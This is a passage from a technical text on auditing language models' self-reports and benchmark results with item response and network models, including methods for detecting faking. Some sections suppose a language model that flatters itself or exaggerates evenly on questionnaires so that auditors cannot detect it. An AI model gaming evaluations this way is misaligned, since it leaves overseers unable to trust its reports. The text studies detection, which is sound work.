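An auditor who maps a language model's answers must first decide whether to reverse-score the reverse-keyed items. If the auditor leaves them as they are, θ measures the tendency to agree, and extraversion shows up in the distances between respondents and items. Outgoing respondents lie near the forward-keyed extraversion items, and quiet ones lie near the reverse-keyed items. With the numbers used above, an outgoing respondent agrees with 62% of the forward-keyed items and 18% of the reverse-keyed ones.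 A respondent that agrees with nearly everything has a high θ and lies between the two groups of items. With θ = 3 and a distance of 1.5 to every item, it agrees with 82% of both kinds.

The map also helps when data are scarce. A human survey usually has one answer per pairing of respondent and item, which is too little to estimate a separate deviation for each pairing. Repeated runs of a language model largely solve this problem. With 30 answers to each item, an auditor can estimate the deviations directly, much as Kriegmair and Wulff did for word ratings with five repetitions, and use the map to summarise them. Statisticians have also built a version of the LSIRM for Likert answers, and researchers have fitted the LSIRM to the benchmark answers of 1,348 language models.

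### One map for each school

The original LSIRM has no level above the respondent. Jin, Jeon and colleagues (2018), in *Multilevel Network Item Response Modeling for Discovering Differences*, combined maps with multilevel data to study high schools in South Korea. In 2009 the education office of Gyeonggi province started an "innovation school" programme to make schooling less competitive and more student-centred. Jin and colleagues compared 16 innovation schools with 46 regular ones, using 3,918 final-year pupils' answers to 72 items on topics such as stress, self-esteem, friendship and citizenship. They reversed the negatively worded items and reduced the five-point answers to agree or disagree.

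Their statistical model is older than the LSIRM and works with pairs of answers. Jin and Jeon (2018) had introduced it for a single group in *A Doubly Latent Space Joint Model for Local Item and Person Dependence*. For pupil *k* in school *m* and items *i* and *j*:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{agrees with both})}{P(\text{does not})}=\theta_{mk}-d(w_{mi},w_{mj})$$

Each school gets its own map, on which two items lie close together if many of its pupils agree with both. Each map's orientation is arbitrary, so the analyst cannot combine the maps by averaging the items' positions. *Hierarchical Network Item Response Modeling for Discovering Differences* (2018), an earlier version of the study, gives an example. In one school two items lie at (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), and in another they lie at (1, 1) and (1, −1). The items are 2 apart in both schools, but averaging puts them both at (0, 0).

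The multilevel part of the model therefore concerns the distances between items, each of which varies from school to school around a shared average. The 72 items have 2,556 such distances. To compare two schools, Jin and colleagues subtracted one school's distance from the other's for each pair of items, squared the differences, added them up, and took the square root. They used the results to draw a map of the schools.

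Innovation and regular schools were mixed together on that map. When Jin and colleagues drew a separate item map for each school system, only two of the 72 items changed groups, one of them "I am worried about everything." Individual schools, however, lay far apart on the map of schools. Pupils at School 10 gave fewer positive answers than pupils at School 2 to most items, but more to about ten, including some about self-efficacy.

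For comparison, Jin and colleagues fitted a multilevel Rasch model. It also showed no clear difference between the systems, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.30. School 10 had the lowest average, at −1.27, compared with −0.25 for School 2. The model did not show the reversal on particular items, because it gives each school a single number that raises or lowers agreement with all 72 items together.

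An analyst could also find such a reversal without a map, by adding a term for each combination of school and item to the multilevel Rasch model, like the term for language model and wording in the previous section. Jin and colleagues compared their method only with the model without this term. Some of the distance between schools must be sampling error, since the average school had only 63 pupils. Because the formula counts only joint agreement, an item that few pupils agree with ends up far from the others whatever its subject.

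Item keying also affected the results. In the earlier version of the study, Jin and colleagues did not reverse-score the negatively worded items, and the multilevel Rasch estimate for School 10 was −0.02, near the average. When items point in opposite directions, low agreement with favourable statements can cancel out high agreement with unfavourable ones. Jin and colleagues therefore warned in that version that θ then reflects a tendency to agree instead of a trait.

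An auditor could replace schools with language models and pupils with personas. Two language models whose personas have the same average extraversion might still differ in which statements have associated responses.

### Links between answers

Network psychometrics mostly borrows its statistical model for yes/no answers from physics. In the 1920s Wilhelm Lenz and Ernst Ising described magnetic particles that point either up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues (2017), in *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics*, explain how the same equation can describe symptoms or answers to a test:

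$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\sum_i\mu_ix_i+\sum_{i<j}\omega_{ij}x_ix_j\right)$$

Each answer x_i is +1 for agreement or −1 for disagreement. The threshold μ_i is the item's tendency towards agreement apart from its links to other items, and ω_ij is the strength of the link between items *i* and *j*. A positive link makes matching answers more likely, and a negative link makes opposite answers more likely. Dividing by Z, the sum of the exponential term over all 2ⁿ possible answer patterns, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

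The formula becomes easier to read for one answer when the others are known:

$$\ln\frac{P(x_i=+1)}{P(x_i=-1)}=2\left(\mu_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\omega_{ij}x_j\right)$$

If an item has a threshold of 0 and a single link of 0.5, respondents agree with it 73% of the time if they agreed with the linked item and 27% of the time if they disagreed with the linked item.

The missing links are also informative. In an example from Marsman and colleagues, chronic worrying is linked to sleep problems, and sleep problems are linked to depressed mood, but worrying and depressed mood are not directly linked. People who worry are still more often depressed, but among people who all sleep badly, knowing who worries does not help predict who is depressed.

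Questionnaires often allow a neutral answer, which the Blume–Capel model, also from physics, can accommodate. It codes the neutral answer as 0 and adds a term −δ_i x_i² to the exponent for each item. With a threshold of 0 and no links, δ = 0 makes all three answers equally probable, and δ = 1 raises the probability of the neutral one to 58%. Because a neutral answer multiplies each of its links by zero, it doesn't push the answers to linked items in either direction. This could suit a language model that often picks the midpoint of a scale.

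A multilevel version lets the network differ between groups. For language model *m*:

$$\mu_i^{(m)}=\mu_i+u_i^{(m)},\qquad \omega_{ij}^{(m)}=\omega_{ij}+v_{ij}^{(m)}$$

The terms μ_i and ω_ij describe the average network, and *u* and *v* are one language model's departures from it. Partial pooling shrinks these departures towards zero when a language model has given few answers. A large variance for *v* would mean that answers to two statements are associated for some language models and not for others.

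Pooling responses from different language models can create links between items that no single language model has. Suppose one language model agrees with each of two items 90% of the time, another does so 10% of the time, and the two answers are unrelated within each. In the combined data the answers match 82% of the time, and fitting an Ising model gives a link of 0.76. This link reflects the difference between the two language models and does not show that the items are related within either one.

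### How strong links produce consistency

Some psychologists treat the network as a theory of the mind as well as a way of describing data. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* sets out the general hypothesis that abilities, symptoms or attitudes occur together because psychological and biological factors interact, not because they share an unobserved common cause.

Jonas Dalege and colleagues applied this idea to attitudes in 2016 with their Causal Attitude Network model. On their account, a voter's attitude to a politician is a network of beliefs ("she is honest"), feelings ("she gives me hope") and behaviour, such as voting for her, that influence one another. People feel some pressure to make these consistent. Stronger links make the attitude more consistent, more resistant to change and a better predictor of behaviour.

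A small calculation shows how links between items create consistency without a trait in the equation. It uses four forward-keyed items with thresholds of 0 and links of equal strength between all of them. The last column shows the results when a remark by the questioner raises all four thresholds to 0.25.

| Strength of each link | All four answers alike, no remark | Average agreement after the remark |
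|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 62% |
| 0.25 | 44% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 84% |

Without the remark, average agreement is 50% in every row. With links of 0.5, four conversations in five end in unanimous answers, half of them all "agree" and half all "disagree". The invented respondent at the end of the first section behaved similarly. The remark moves average agreement by 12 points when the items are unconnected and by 34 points when the links are strong, so consistent answers can be very easy to sway.

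This is consistent with the idea that strong attitudes resist change, because the resistance arises once a pattern of answers is in place. Suppose three of the four answers are already "agree" and the questioner pushes against agreement on the fourth, lowering its threshold to −0.5. With links of 0.5, the log odds of agreement are 2 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 2, a probability of 88%. Without links, the probability would be 27%. A language model starting a new conversation does not yet have such a pattern.

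### Common cause or mutual influence

A latent trait and a network of mutual influences are very different explanations of why answers agree, but they can predict exactly the same data. In the first section's group of outgoing and quiet people, 34% agree with both of two items, 34% with neither, and 16% with each one alone. An Ising model with two thresholds of 0 and a link of 0.377 gives the same four percentages without assuming that some people are outgoing and others quiet.

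The match extends to any number of items. If every pair has the same positive link ω, the links contribute ½ω*s*² to the exponent, apart from a constant, where *s* is the sum of the answers. A standard identity rewrites this contribution as an average over a new variable θ, with φ the density of the normal distribution:

$$e^{\frac{1}{2}\omega s^2}=\int e^{\sqrt{\omega}\,s\,\theta}\,\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

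Because *s* is a sum, the exponential inside the integral splits into one factor per item. The answers are therefore independent once θ is fixed, and the log odds of agreeing with item *i* are 2(μ_i + √ω θ). This is the Rasch formula with a common discrimination of 2√ω. Marsman and colleagues prove that the network with equal links, which physicists call the Curie–Weiss model, is equivalent to a form of the Rasch model. The trait in this form need not follow a bell curve. With four items and links of 0.5, its distribution has two peaks, one for conversations where nearly every answer is "agree" and one for those where nearly every answer is "disagree".

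*Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016) also shows that networks with unequal links correspond to item response models with several traits. An exact match may need almost as many traits as there are items. If a few traits are enough, a few groups of items account for most of the network's links.

A good fit therefore cannot show whether a common cause or mutual influence produced the answers. An auditor cannot conclude from strong links in an Ising model of self-reports that the language model's "beliefs" support one another, or from a fitted item response model that the system has a trait. *A tutorial on causal network simulation and exploration* accordingly treats an Ising network of depression symptoms only as a list of candidate connections, and uses a separate model for how symptoms cause one another. In *Possible futures for network psychometrics*, Borsboom (2022),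 a founder of the approach, criticises the poor state of the theories behind network models and the blurred line between exploring data and drawing inferences from it.

Experiments can show where the links between answers come from, which a good model fit cannot, and language models are better suited to these experiments than people are. An auditor can give the whole questionnaire in one conversation, then give each item in a separate conversation. Links that disappear in the separate conversations came from the sequence of answers, while those that remain must have some other source, such as the prompt, the persona or differences between language models. An auditor can also write one answer into the conversation and see which other answers change.

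### Many links, few language models

*A Recent Development of a Network Approach to Assessment Data* suggests removing θ from the LSIRM, which makes it more like the Ising model. The remaining easiness term works like a threshold, and the distance term works like the links. A trait could then show up as a dense cluster of items on the map. With θ included, the map contains only what the trait does not explain, so its layout depends on which traits the analyst has assumed. *Multidimensional Latent Space Item Response Models* examines this dependence.

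*Network Approaches to Binary Assessment Data* (2025) compares the Ising model and the LSIRM on yes/no psychological data. The Ising model's results depend on the choice of regularisation, a family of techniques that shrink or remove weak links. The best choice depends on the density of the true network, which the analyst has to guess with real data. The LSIRM captures dependencies between symptoms well in both sparse and dense networks. It also places individual respondents on the map, which is useful in an audit of one language model. However, AI studies lack respondents, and neither advantage solves that problem.

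An Ising model for *n* items has *n* thresholds and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. With 12 items, it has 12 + 66 = 78 parameters. With 300 items, roughly the length of a long personality questionnaire, it has 300 + 44,850 = 45,150. A multilevel version with a full network for each of 50 language models would have 3,900 parameters for 12 items, before any pooling.

Psychiatric studies can draw on far more respondents than studies of language models. *Correcting for selection bias after conditioning on a sum score* takes its starting values from a network of 14 depression symptoms that other researchers had estimated from 8,937 people. That network has 105 parameters, or about 85 people per parameter. A study of 50 language models and 12 items has fewer respondents than parameters. Twelve yes/no items allow 4,096 answer patterns, of which 50 models can produce at most 50.

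Respondents also have to differ in their answers to each item. If all 50 language models agree that they try to be helpful, the data contain no information about that item's links to other items. Items that nearly everyone endorses can look more central to an Ising network than they are. *Exploring autism spectrum profiles via network analysis of parent-reported ASSQ patterns* therefore checks whether an item's apparent importance rises with the share of positive answers, and repeats the analysis without reducing the three-point answers to two. Sample-size rules are little help here. According to *Which Estimation Method to Choose in Network Psychometrics*, researchers lacked concrete guidelines, especially for skewed and ordered answers.

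The LSIRM needs fewer parameters for a long questionnaire. Each respondent has a trait level and two coordinates, each item has an easiness and two coordinates, and there is one γ. For 50 language models and 300 items, that is 3 × 350 + 1 = 1,051 parameters, estimated from 15,000 answers. The map could describe those 50 systems fairly well, but a sample of 50, many of them related, provides little evidence about whether its clusters would reappear with another 50.

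#### Regularisation

Researchers usually estimate an Ising network from limited data by predicting each item from all the others with logistic regression, using a penalty on the size of the links that shrinks weak ones to exactly zero. *Identification of the central symptoms of neuropsychiatric symptoms among older adults* uses this method, known as eLasso, for a network of 12 symptoms. It sets the strength of the penalty using a criterion that counts each retained link against the model. It also checks beforehand that no two symptoms are near-duplicates. Personality questionnaires need the same check, since two paraphrases of one statement will have a strong link just because they mean the same thing.

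With 12 items, 50 respondents and the setting used in that study, each link has to raise twice the log-likelihood by ln 50 + 0.5 × ln 11, or about 5.1. If two items each split 50 language models evenly, and the other ten items are ignored, the procedure keeps the link only if about 33 of the 50 models give matching answers to the two items. Chance alone would give 25. A true link of 0.25 produces only about 31 matches on average, so the procedure would drop it more often than not. Yet links of that strength raised unanimity from 12.5% to 44% in the four-item example.

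Regularisation also assumes that most links are absent. This may be reasonable for symptoms, but it suits a personality scale badly. If ten items reflect one trait, all 45 pairs are linked, and each link is weak because the other eight items already reveal most of the trait. A sparse network estimated from such answers would mostly reflect the penalty. The LSIRM also depends on such assumptions. Its usual prior distribution draws all positions towards the centre of the map, and it affects the layout more when there are few answers.

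Because of the equivalence described above, an analyst can also reduce the number of parameters by assuming that a few traits account for all the links. With five traits, 300 items need about 1,800 parameters instead of 45,150. However, this assumes the simple structure that the network was supposed to test.

#### Repeated runs

Running 50 language models 30 times each gives 1,500 rows of data, but how much the extra rows help depends on what connects the answers within a row. If each item has its own conversation and the prompt never changes, the seventh answer to one item has no special relation to the seventh answer to another. An analyst could shuffle the answers within each column of one language model's data without losing any information, so a network estimated from that data alone would have links only by chance. The repeated runs still make the language model's agreement rate for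 each item more precise, which reduces the noise in comparisons between language models.

If each run is a single conversation containing the whole questionnaire, the rows are genuine units, and the auditor can estimate a network for one language model. The network's links then include the influence of earlier answers on later ones, though changing the item order between runs at least prevents one fixed sequence from shaping the result. If each run instead has its own persona, the links show how the language model connects traits in the characters it plays, but not necessarily how it answers without an assigned persona.

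In all of these designs, a network meant to describe how systems differ from one another still rests on 50 language models.

*Estimating causal effects on psychological networks using item response theory* shows how to use item response models when a network is too large to estimate directly. The method estimates an intervention's effects on the overall level of the answers and on the strength of the connections among them, so auditors may not need to estimate the individual links. In data from 72 randomised trials in education, health and social science, interventions often changed the strength of the connections independently of the average level. An auditor could randomly assign an opening remark to conversations and estimate the same two effects. For example, the remark might make a language model's answers more uniform within each conversation without changing its average conscientiousness.

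## What answer patterns can reveal in principle

When an opening remark changes a language model's answers, it might have altered the trait that the language model reports, made the language model agree with more statements of every kind, or drawn it towards answers that sound good. Each of these changes would produce a different pattern across items, so an auditor can often distinguish them by fitting a statistical model with a term for each. This method does not work when the language model exaggerates evenly on every item.

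### One equation for a self-report

The equation below is an illustrative combination of published components, not itself a published statistical model. It joins the trait, wording and distance terms of the previous sections to a response bias and a desirability term. For language model *m* giving a yes/no answer to item *i* in wording *w*:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y_{mwi}=1)}{P(Y_{mwi}=0)}=\beta_i+k_i(\theta_m+v_{mw})+c_m+s_i\lambda_m-\gamma\,d_{mi}$$

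The easiness β_i and the distance term γd_mi come from the latent space item response model. The trait is θ_m, and k_i is 1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The wording effect v_mw is how much one wording raises or lowers the trait that this language model reports. The response bias c_m raises agreement with every item, regardless of content. The desirability of agreeing with an item is s_i, and λ_m (lambda) is how strongly the respondent leans towards desirable answers. If each run is a single conversation containing the whole questionnaire, the equation needs another term for the run.

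The desirability term comes from research on job applicants who fake personality tests. In *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data*, Seitz, Wetzel and colleagues (2024) use a version for rating scales that gives every answer option its own weight. On a seven-point item, the trait weights rise from 0 to 6. The desirability weights also rise from 0 to 6 if strong agreement looks best, but they run 0, 2, 4, 6, 4, 2, 0 if the midpoint does. To set the weights for real items, they asked two groups of 152 and 196 people which answer would look best in an applicant for a leadership job.

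Each term places its own demand on the design of the study.

| Term | What the study needs | What the term merges with otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Trait, θ | Several items on the trait, answered by several respondents | Item easiness |
| Wording, v | The same items in several wordings | The trait |
| Response bias, c | Both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items | The trait |
| Desirability, λ | Outside ratings of desirability, which must vary among items with the same keying | The trait or the response bias |
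| Distance, γd | Many items, with repeated runs or many respondents | Any influence that the other terms leave out |

Two terms cannot be told apart when they change the answers in the same proportions on every item, as θ and c do if all the items are forward-keyed. The same is true of θ and λ if the desirable answer always indicates more of the trait. Seitz and colleagues point out that their model is not identified with one trait and such items, which means that many combinations of values fit the data equally well. Ordinary questionnaires come close to this. In two earlier studies, desirability rose with the trait for 87.5% and 94.5% of the personality items.

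Even with well-chosen items, λ only compares respondents with one another. Suppose every language model leans towards desirable answers to the same degree, perhaps because developers all train their systems to behave well in the same ways. The shared leaning then raises the statistical model's estimates of how easy those answers are to give, and a comparison among the systems will not show it. Seitz and colleagues set the average of their faking term to zero, so a score of 0 means an average amount of faking for that sample.

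### Five respondents

Suppose six items, three forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed, all have an easiness of 0, and distance has no effect. The table gives each respondent's probability of agreeing with each item. Every respondent has a trait level of 0 except the one in the last row.

| Respondent | Items 1 and 2 (forward) | Item 3 (forward) | Item 4 (reverse) | Items 5 and 6 (reverse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
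| Stable and candid | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Erratic: wording moves the reported trait to 2 or −2 | 0.88 or 0.12 | 0.88 or 0.12 | 0.12 or 0.88 | 0.12 or 0.88 |
| Biased towards agreement, c = 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Favourable by one logit on items 1, 2 and 4 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Favourable by one logit on every item | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Stable and candid, θ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

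The erratic and candid respondents both agree half the time when their answers are averaged over wordings. An auditor can distinguish them only by comparing answers across wordings, where the erratic respondent has a large v. A respondent that ignored the items and answered at random would also agree half the time, but an auditor could detect it by using items of different easiness. A candid respondent with θ = 0 agrees 88% of the time with an item of easiness 2 and 12% of the time with an item of easiness −2, while the random one agrees 50% of the time with both.

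Simple checks of this kind work well on people. *Careless responding detection revisited* compared statistical indices with bogus items, which researchers plant in a questionnaire to catch inattention. Checking whether a person gave similar answers to near-synonyms, or opposite answers to near-opposites, was as accurate as averaging eight bogus items. The person-fit statistic lz, which measures how improbable someone's answers are given their estimated trait level, was less accurate.

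The respondent biased towards agreement is a milder version of the one in the first section that ticked "Very Accurate" for every item. In both cases, the contradictions show only in the separate answers.

After reverse-scoring, the selectively favourable respondent gives the favourable answer 73% of the time on three items and 50% of the time on the other three. A single pass through the questionnaire would not reveal this difference, because the expected counts are 2.2 and 1.5 favourable answers out of three. With 30 runs per item, they are about 66 and 45 out of 90, a gap of more than three standard errors. The favoured items must also include both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed ones, or the pattern could be explained by a response bias. If the respondent had favoured the three forward-keyed items instead, its probabilities would have been 0.73 on those and 0.50 on the rest, exactly what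 a candid trait of 0.5 with a response bias of 0.5 would produce.

### Why an even shift is invisible

The last two rows of the table are identical, although one respondent has an average trait and exaggerates on every item, while the other is candid and has a higher trait. Exaggerating by an amount δ (delta) on every item replaces k_iθ in the equation with k_i(θ + δ), which is also the expression for a candid respondent whose trait is θ + δ. Both respondents therefore have the same probability of producing any given set of answers, and any statistic calculated from those answers has the same distribution for both, whether it is Cronbach's alpha, a person-fit statistic, the links of an item network or a position on a map. Collecting more answers would make the estimate of θ + δ more precise but would not separate θ from δ.

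A cruder exaggeration can show up in the answer pattern. A genuine rise of one unit in θ raises the log odds by 2 on an item with discrimination 2, and by 0.5 on an item with discrimination 0.5. A respondent that exaggerated by adding one logit to both would move too little on the first item and too far on the second. However, a language model playing a conscientious character might get these proportions right without calculating anything, if it has learned from human writing how conscientious people describe themselves.

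Exaggeration can make a questionnaire look more reliable. Brown and Böckenholt (2022), in *Intermittent Faking of Personality Profiles in High-Stakes Assessments*, list inflated alpha and inflated correlations between unrelated traits among its known effects. Suppose respondents to the ten-item extraversion scale from the first section vary as much in how much they exaggerate as they do in extraversion, and the two are unrelated. If the items have equal variances, the average correlation between them rises from .31 to .47 and alpha from .82 to .90, although half of the variance the items share now comes from exaggeration.

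### How well detection has worked on people

People who fake their answers rarely distort all items equally, which leaves a pattern that detection methods can use. In *An Item-Level Analysis for Detecting Faking on Personality Tests*, Liu and Zhang (2020) had students answer honestly and then fake. The item parameters shifted significantly for 50.0% of the neuroticism items but only 18.8% of the conscientiousness items.

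One of the clearest tests of an item response method comes from a US Army experiment, which Zickar and Drasgow (1996) analysed in *Detecting Faking on a Personality Instrument Using Appropriateness Measurement*. Some people answered a personality questionnaire honestly, others tried to present themselves in a good light, and a third group did so after coaching with feedback on three practice items. Zickar and Drasgow assumed that a faker answers some items as though θ were half a unit higher and answers the rest honestly, like the selectively favourable respondent in the table. They identified the fakeable items by comparing small subsamples of honest and coached people, then excluded those people from the test. For everyone else, they calculated how much more probable the person's answers were if the person was faking than if the person was honest.

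They compared this ratio with a conventional social desirability scale, whose 13 items each have one answer that looks especially good. The table shows the percentage of fakers that each method caught when it wrongly flagged 5% or 0.5% of honest people. The item response figures are averages over pairs of traits.

| Method | Coached, 5% false alarms | Uncoached, 5% | Coached, 0.5% | Uncoached, 0.5% |
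|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item response method | 53% | 26% | 30% | 9% |
| Social desirability scale | 62% | 28% | 14% | 1% |

Suppose 300 of 1,000 uncoached applicants fake. At the 5% setting, the item response method would flag only 78 of the fakers, along with 35 honest applicants. Zickar and Drasgow judged both methods too weak for most practical uses. They also noted that the proportion of fakeable items matters. There was little to detect when only three of a scale's 20 items were fakeable, but if nearly all were, fakers would be hard to tell from honest people with high scores.

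Newer indices have done better. Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *On the utility of indirect methods for detecting faking*, compared 12 ways of detecting faking from the answers themselves and found that combinations of them matched or beat direct measures such as lie scales. One of the three best was the proportion of answers at the desirable end of the scale. Its weakness in an audit is that a language model that really was careful and considerate would also choose those answers. *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring* (2023) found no association between scores on a lie scale and faking, even for individual items.

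In *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, Seitz and Ulitzsch (2026) used the time 1,824 job applicants took on each item, as well as their answers, to identify who was faking and on which items. This method is harder to apply to a language model, because its response time depends largely on output length and server load.

Brown and Böckenholt treat faking as a series of separate decisions. In their statistical model, each report is either "real", reflecting the applicant's traits, or "ideal", reflecting the applicant's idea of a good candidate. They applied the model to scores on 32 personality scales from 762 applicants for analytical jobs at a large US retailer, and estimated that 51% of the reports were ideal. Each step up a three-level rating of a scale's importance to the job multiplied the odds of an ideal report by 1.55.

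Their simulations also show that a statistical model can fit well overall and still reproduce individual scores poorly. This happened when simulated applicants faked some scales and not others, but the model gave each applicant one constant faking tendency. A standard chi-square test rejected the model in only 8.9% of 500 datasets, compared with the roughly 5% expected for a correct model. The test compares correlations across the whole group, and those hardly changed. An auditor who wants to know about one language model should therefore compare the statistical model's predictions with that language model's own answers.

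### What breaks the tie

#### Items on which the trait looks bad

An auditor can separate a high trait from a desire to please by including items on which more of the trait is undesirable. Persistence is usually a virtue, but "I carry on with a task after the user tells me to stop" describes an undesirable form of it. Suppose an auditor writes six forward-keyed persistence items, three where agreement looks good and three where it looks bad. A candid respondent with θ = 1 agrees with each of the six 73% of the time. A respondent with θ = 0 that leans towards desirable answers by one logit agrees with each of the first three 73% of the time and each of the others 27% of the time.

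Seitz and colleagues tested the approach on 1,070 people. They took 60 items from an established Big Five questionnaire and reworded some of them to create 65 more whose desirability was less closely tied to the trait. Participants answered all 125 items twice, once honestly and once as applicants for a leadership job, with double pay for the 10% who best matched the advertised profile. When people answered as applicants, their answers moved up by an average of 0.74 points on the seven-point scale for items whose desirability rose steadily with the trait, and down by 0.58 for items whose desirability fell steadily.

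Seitz and colleagues then tested whether adding a desirability term could recover the honest trait estimates from the application answers. The term brought the application estimates closer to the honest ones in 22 of 25 comparisons, and the improvement was significant in 19. But it made almost no practical difference in item sets that included items with falling desirability. Those sets generally gave better estimates with or without the term, so balancing the items protected the scores more than adding the term did.

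The method depends on knowing what the respondent regards as desirable. Kleinbub and Seitz (2026), in *When Perceptions of Social Desirability Differ*, point out that it assumes everyone sees desirability alike, and that researchers had not tested this. The assumption is even less secure for language models if people supply the desirability ratings. Some respondents may also ignore the trait and answer purely from desirability. Seitz, Alagöz and Meiser (2025), in *Disentangling Qualitatively Different Faking Strategies in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, allow for such respondents and found a group of them in three high-stakes datasets. Such respondents' answers contain no information about θ.

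Good scores on every trait in a questionnaire do not by themselves show that a language model is faking. Developers try to make their systems helpful, careful and even-tempered together. If they succeed, the language model's real dispositions will all lie in the desirable direction, and a general desirability term meant to capture faking will also capture part of its good character.

#### The same respondent under different incentives

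An auditor can also change what the respondent stands to gain. If θ stays the same and only λ changes, the log odds for item i change by s_i times the change in λ, regardless of θ. The evenly exaggerating respondent in the table would fall from 0.73 to 0.50 on the forward-keyed items once it had no reason to exaggerate, while the candid respondent with θ = 1 would stay at 0.73.

Mentioning a reward also changes the prompt's wording, so the auditor needs several neutral wordings to measure how much answers vary for other reasons. The comparison also detects only the part of λ that responds to the incentive. Seitz and colleagues could treat the honest condition as a benchmark because their participants had no obvious motive to fake in it. But a language model that learned in training to habitually describe itself in flattering terms may give the same answers in both conditions, and the difference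 would then be zero.

#### Outside evidence

The last way to break the tie is to measure the trait, or something close to it, without asking the respondent. Brown and Böckenholt compared applicants' self-reports with their scores on a numerical reasoning test. Among the reports that their statistical model classed as real, higher scores went with a stronger professed liking for working with data (standardised coefficient .40). Among the ideal reports, the coefficient was .09. A verbal test showed a similar contrast, .35 against .07, for professed interest in evaluating information critically. Ideal reports also vary less than real ones, which can by itself weaken a correlation, but the test scores still supported the classification in a way that the questionnaire alone could not.

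For a language model the natural outside evidence is its behaviour, which can expose an exaggeration that its answers hide.

### Clusters depend on the trait model

An auditor may also look for incoherence in the distance term, in clusters of items on the map that the traits don't explain, though the map's layout depends on which traits are in the equation. *Multidimensional Latent Space Item Response Models* shows how much the choice of traits matters, using a reasoning test that 1,803 people took. The test has 56 items, eight for each of seven stages of development.

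A model with a single trait placed the items in seven clusters on the map, one for each stage, and estimated the weight of distance at 2.66. When the same answers from the same people were analyzed with a separate trait for each stage and a discrimination parameter for each item, the clusters disappeared and the weight fell to 0.88. The clusters had reflected differences between stages that a single trait could not account for.

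If an auditor fitted a single trait to a perfectly coherent language model's answers to a Big Five questionnaire, the items would tend to form a cluster for each of the five traits. An analyst could also mistake a tendency to give favourable answers for a substantive trait. Suppose several systems give favourable answers to the same group of items, some more than others. Adding a second trait for that group will remove the cluster, but a social desirability term would describe the answers just as well.

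Some association remained in the larger statistical model of the reasoning test. The eight items for one stage separated into two groups of four, which had appeared as one tight cluster in the single-trait map. Items that remain associated might share a phrase, a format or a topic, or one answer might sound better than the other on all of them. An auditor can test these explanations by rewording the items or collecting desirability ratings, then refitting the statistical model to see whether the cluster is still there.

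The number of traits included also changes how individuals are described. In data on symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, the same study compared two people with nearly identical trait scores. They were far apart on the map and had clearly different symptom profiles when inattention and hyperactivity were separate traits, but were much closer together, with fairly similar profiles, when there was only one trait. If the two had been language models, whether they seemed to answer alike would have depended on how many traits an auditor chose to include.

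## Tests on benchmark answers, where the truth is known

An auditor who finds an unexplained cluster of self-reports has no list of right answers to check an explanation against. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare language models, include an answer key for every item. A single benchmark can have thousands of items, and public leaderboards hold results for thousands of language models. Researchers can fit the same statistical models to these results, form a diagnosis from the pattern of successes and failures, and check it against the key.

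### Items that cluster by their correct answer

In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fitted the latent space item response model (LSIRM) to results on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The data came from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and covered 1,348 language models and 5,761 items in 24 tasks. The models included fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, all well behind current systems.

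Here θ stands for a language model's overall performance, and an item lies close to the models that do unexpectedly well on it. Luo and colleagues marked each item with its correct answer only after fitting the map. In one task, Navigation, the 250 items had separated into two groups, the 145 whose correct answer is "No" and the 105 whose correct answer is "Yes".

To measure this clustering, they took each item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task and calculated *O*, the average share of neighbours with the same correct answer. They then shuffled the correct answers among the items of each task 200 times and calculated *N*, the average share after shuffling:

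$$A=\frac{O-N}{1-N}$$

This alignment is 0 if neighbours match no more often than by chance, and 1 if they always match. In Navigation, shuffling gives an *N* of about 0.51, so if 90% of neighbours matched, the alignment would be 0.39/0.49, or 0.80. Across all the yes/no items, the actual alignment was 0.96.

The results of individual language models suggest why. In a task called Web of Lies, BgGPT, a version of Gemma 2, got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong. Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Answering "Yes" every time or "No" every time would produce these results, and the two models' total scores were almost equal, at 49% and 51%. A third model, calme, did well on both kinds of item, getting 111 of the 122 "Yes" items and 118 of the 128 "No" items right.

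Luo and colleagues then added answer effects to the equation, which raise or lower a language model's log odds of success depending on which answer is correct. One version has an effect for each of 41 correct answers, and another has an effect for each of the 123 combinations of task and answer. They re-estimated everything, including the map, for each version. The table shows the alignment that remained.

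| Correct answers | Items | No answer effects | Effect per answer | Effect per task and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/No | 937 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| True/False | 250 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Valid/Invalid | 250 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Letters (A, B, C …) | 4,074 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Numbers | 250 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The diagnosis held up well. The map showed a structure, the answer key showed what the clustered items had in common, and adding a term for that property removed most of the structure. But the drop in alignment is not independent evidence, because Luo and colleagues chose the term to match what they saw on the map.

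Luo and colleagues also tested whether the map still held any information once the answer effects were in the equation. They hid about a tenth of the results from 100 of the language models, fitted the statistical model to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They repeated this ten times with different results hidden. They scored the predictions by log loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the statistical model gave to the actual result. With effects for task and answer alone, the log loss was 0.354. Adding the map lowered it to 0.332, with an improvement in all ten repetitions, and raised the typical value of *p* from about 70% to 72%. The gain is small but consistent, so the language models differed in more than their overall performance and their tendencies towards particular answers. The hidden results came from the same language models and items as the rest, so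 the test does not show that the map would help with new ones.

### What the adjustment did to the ranking

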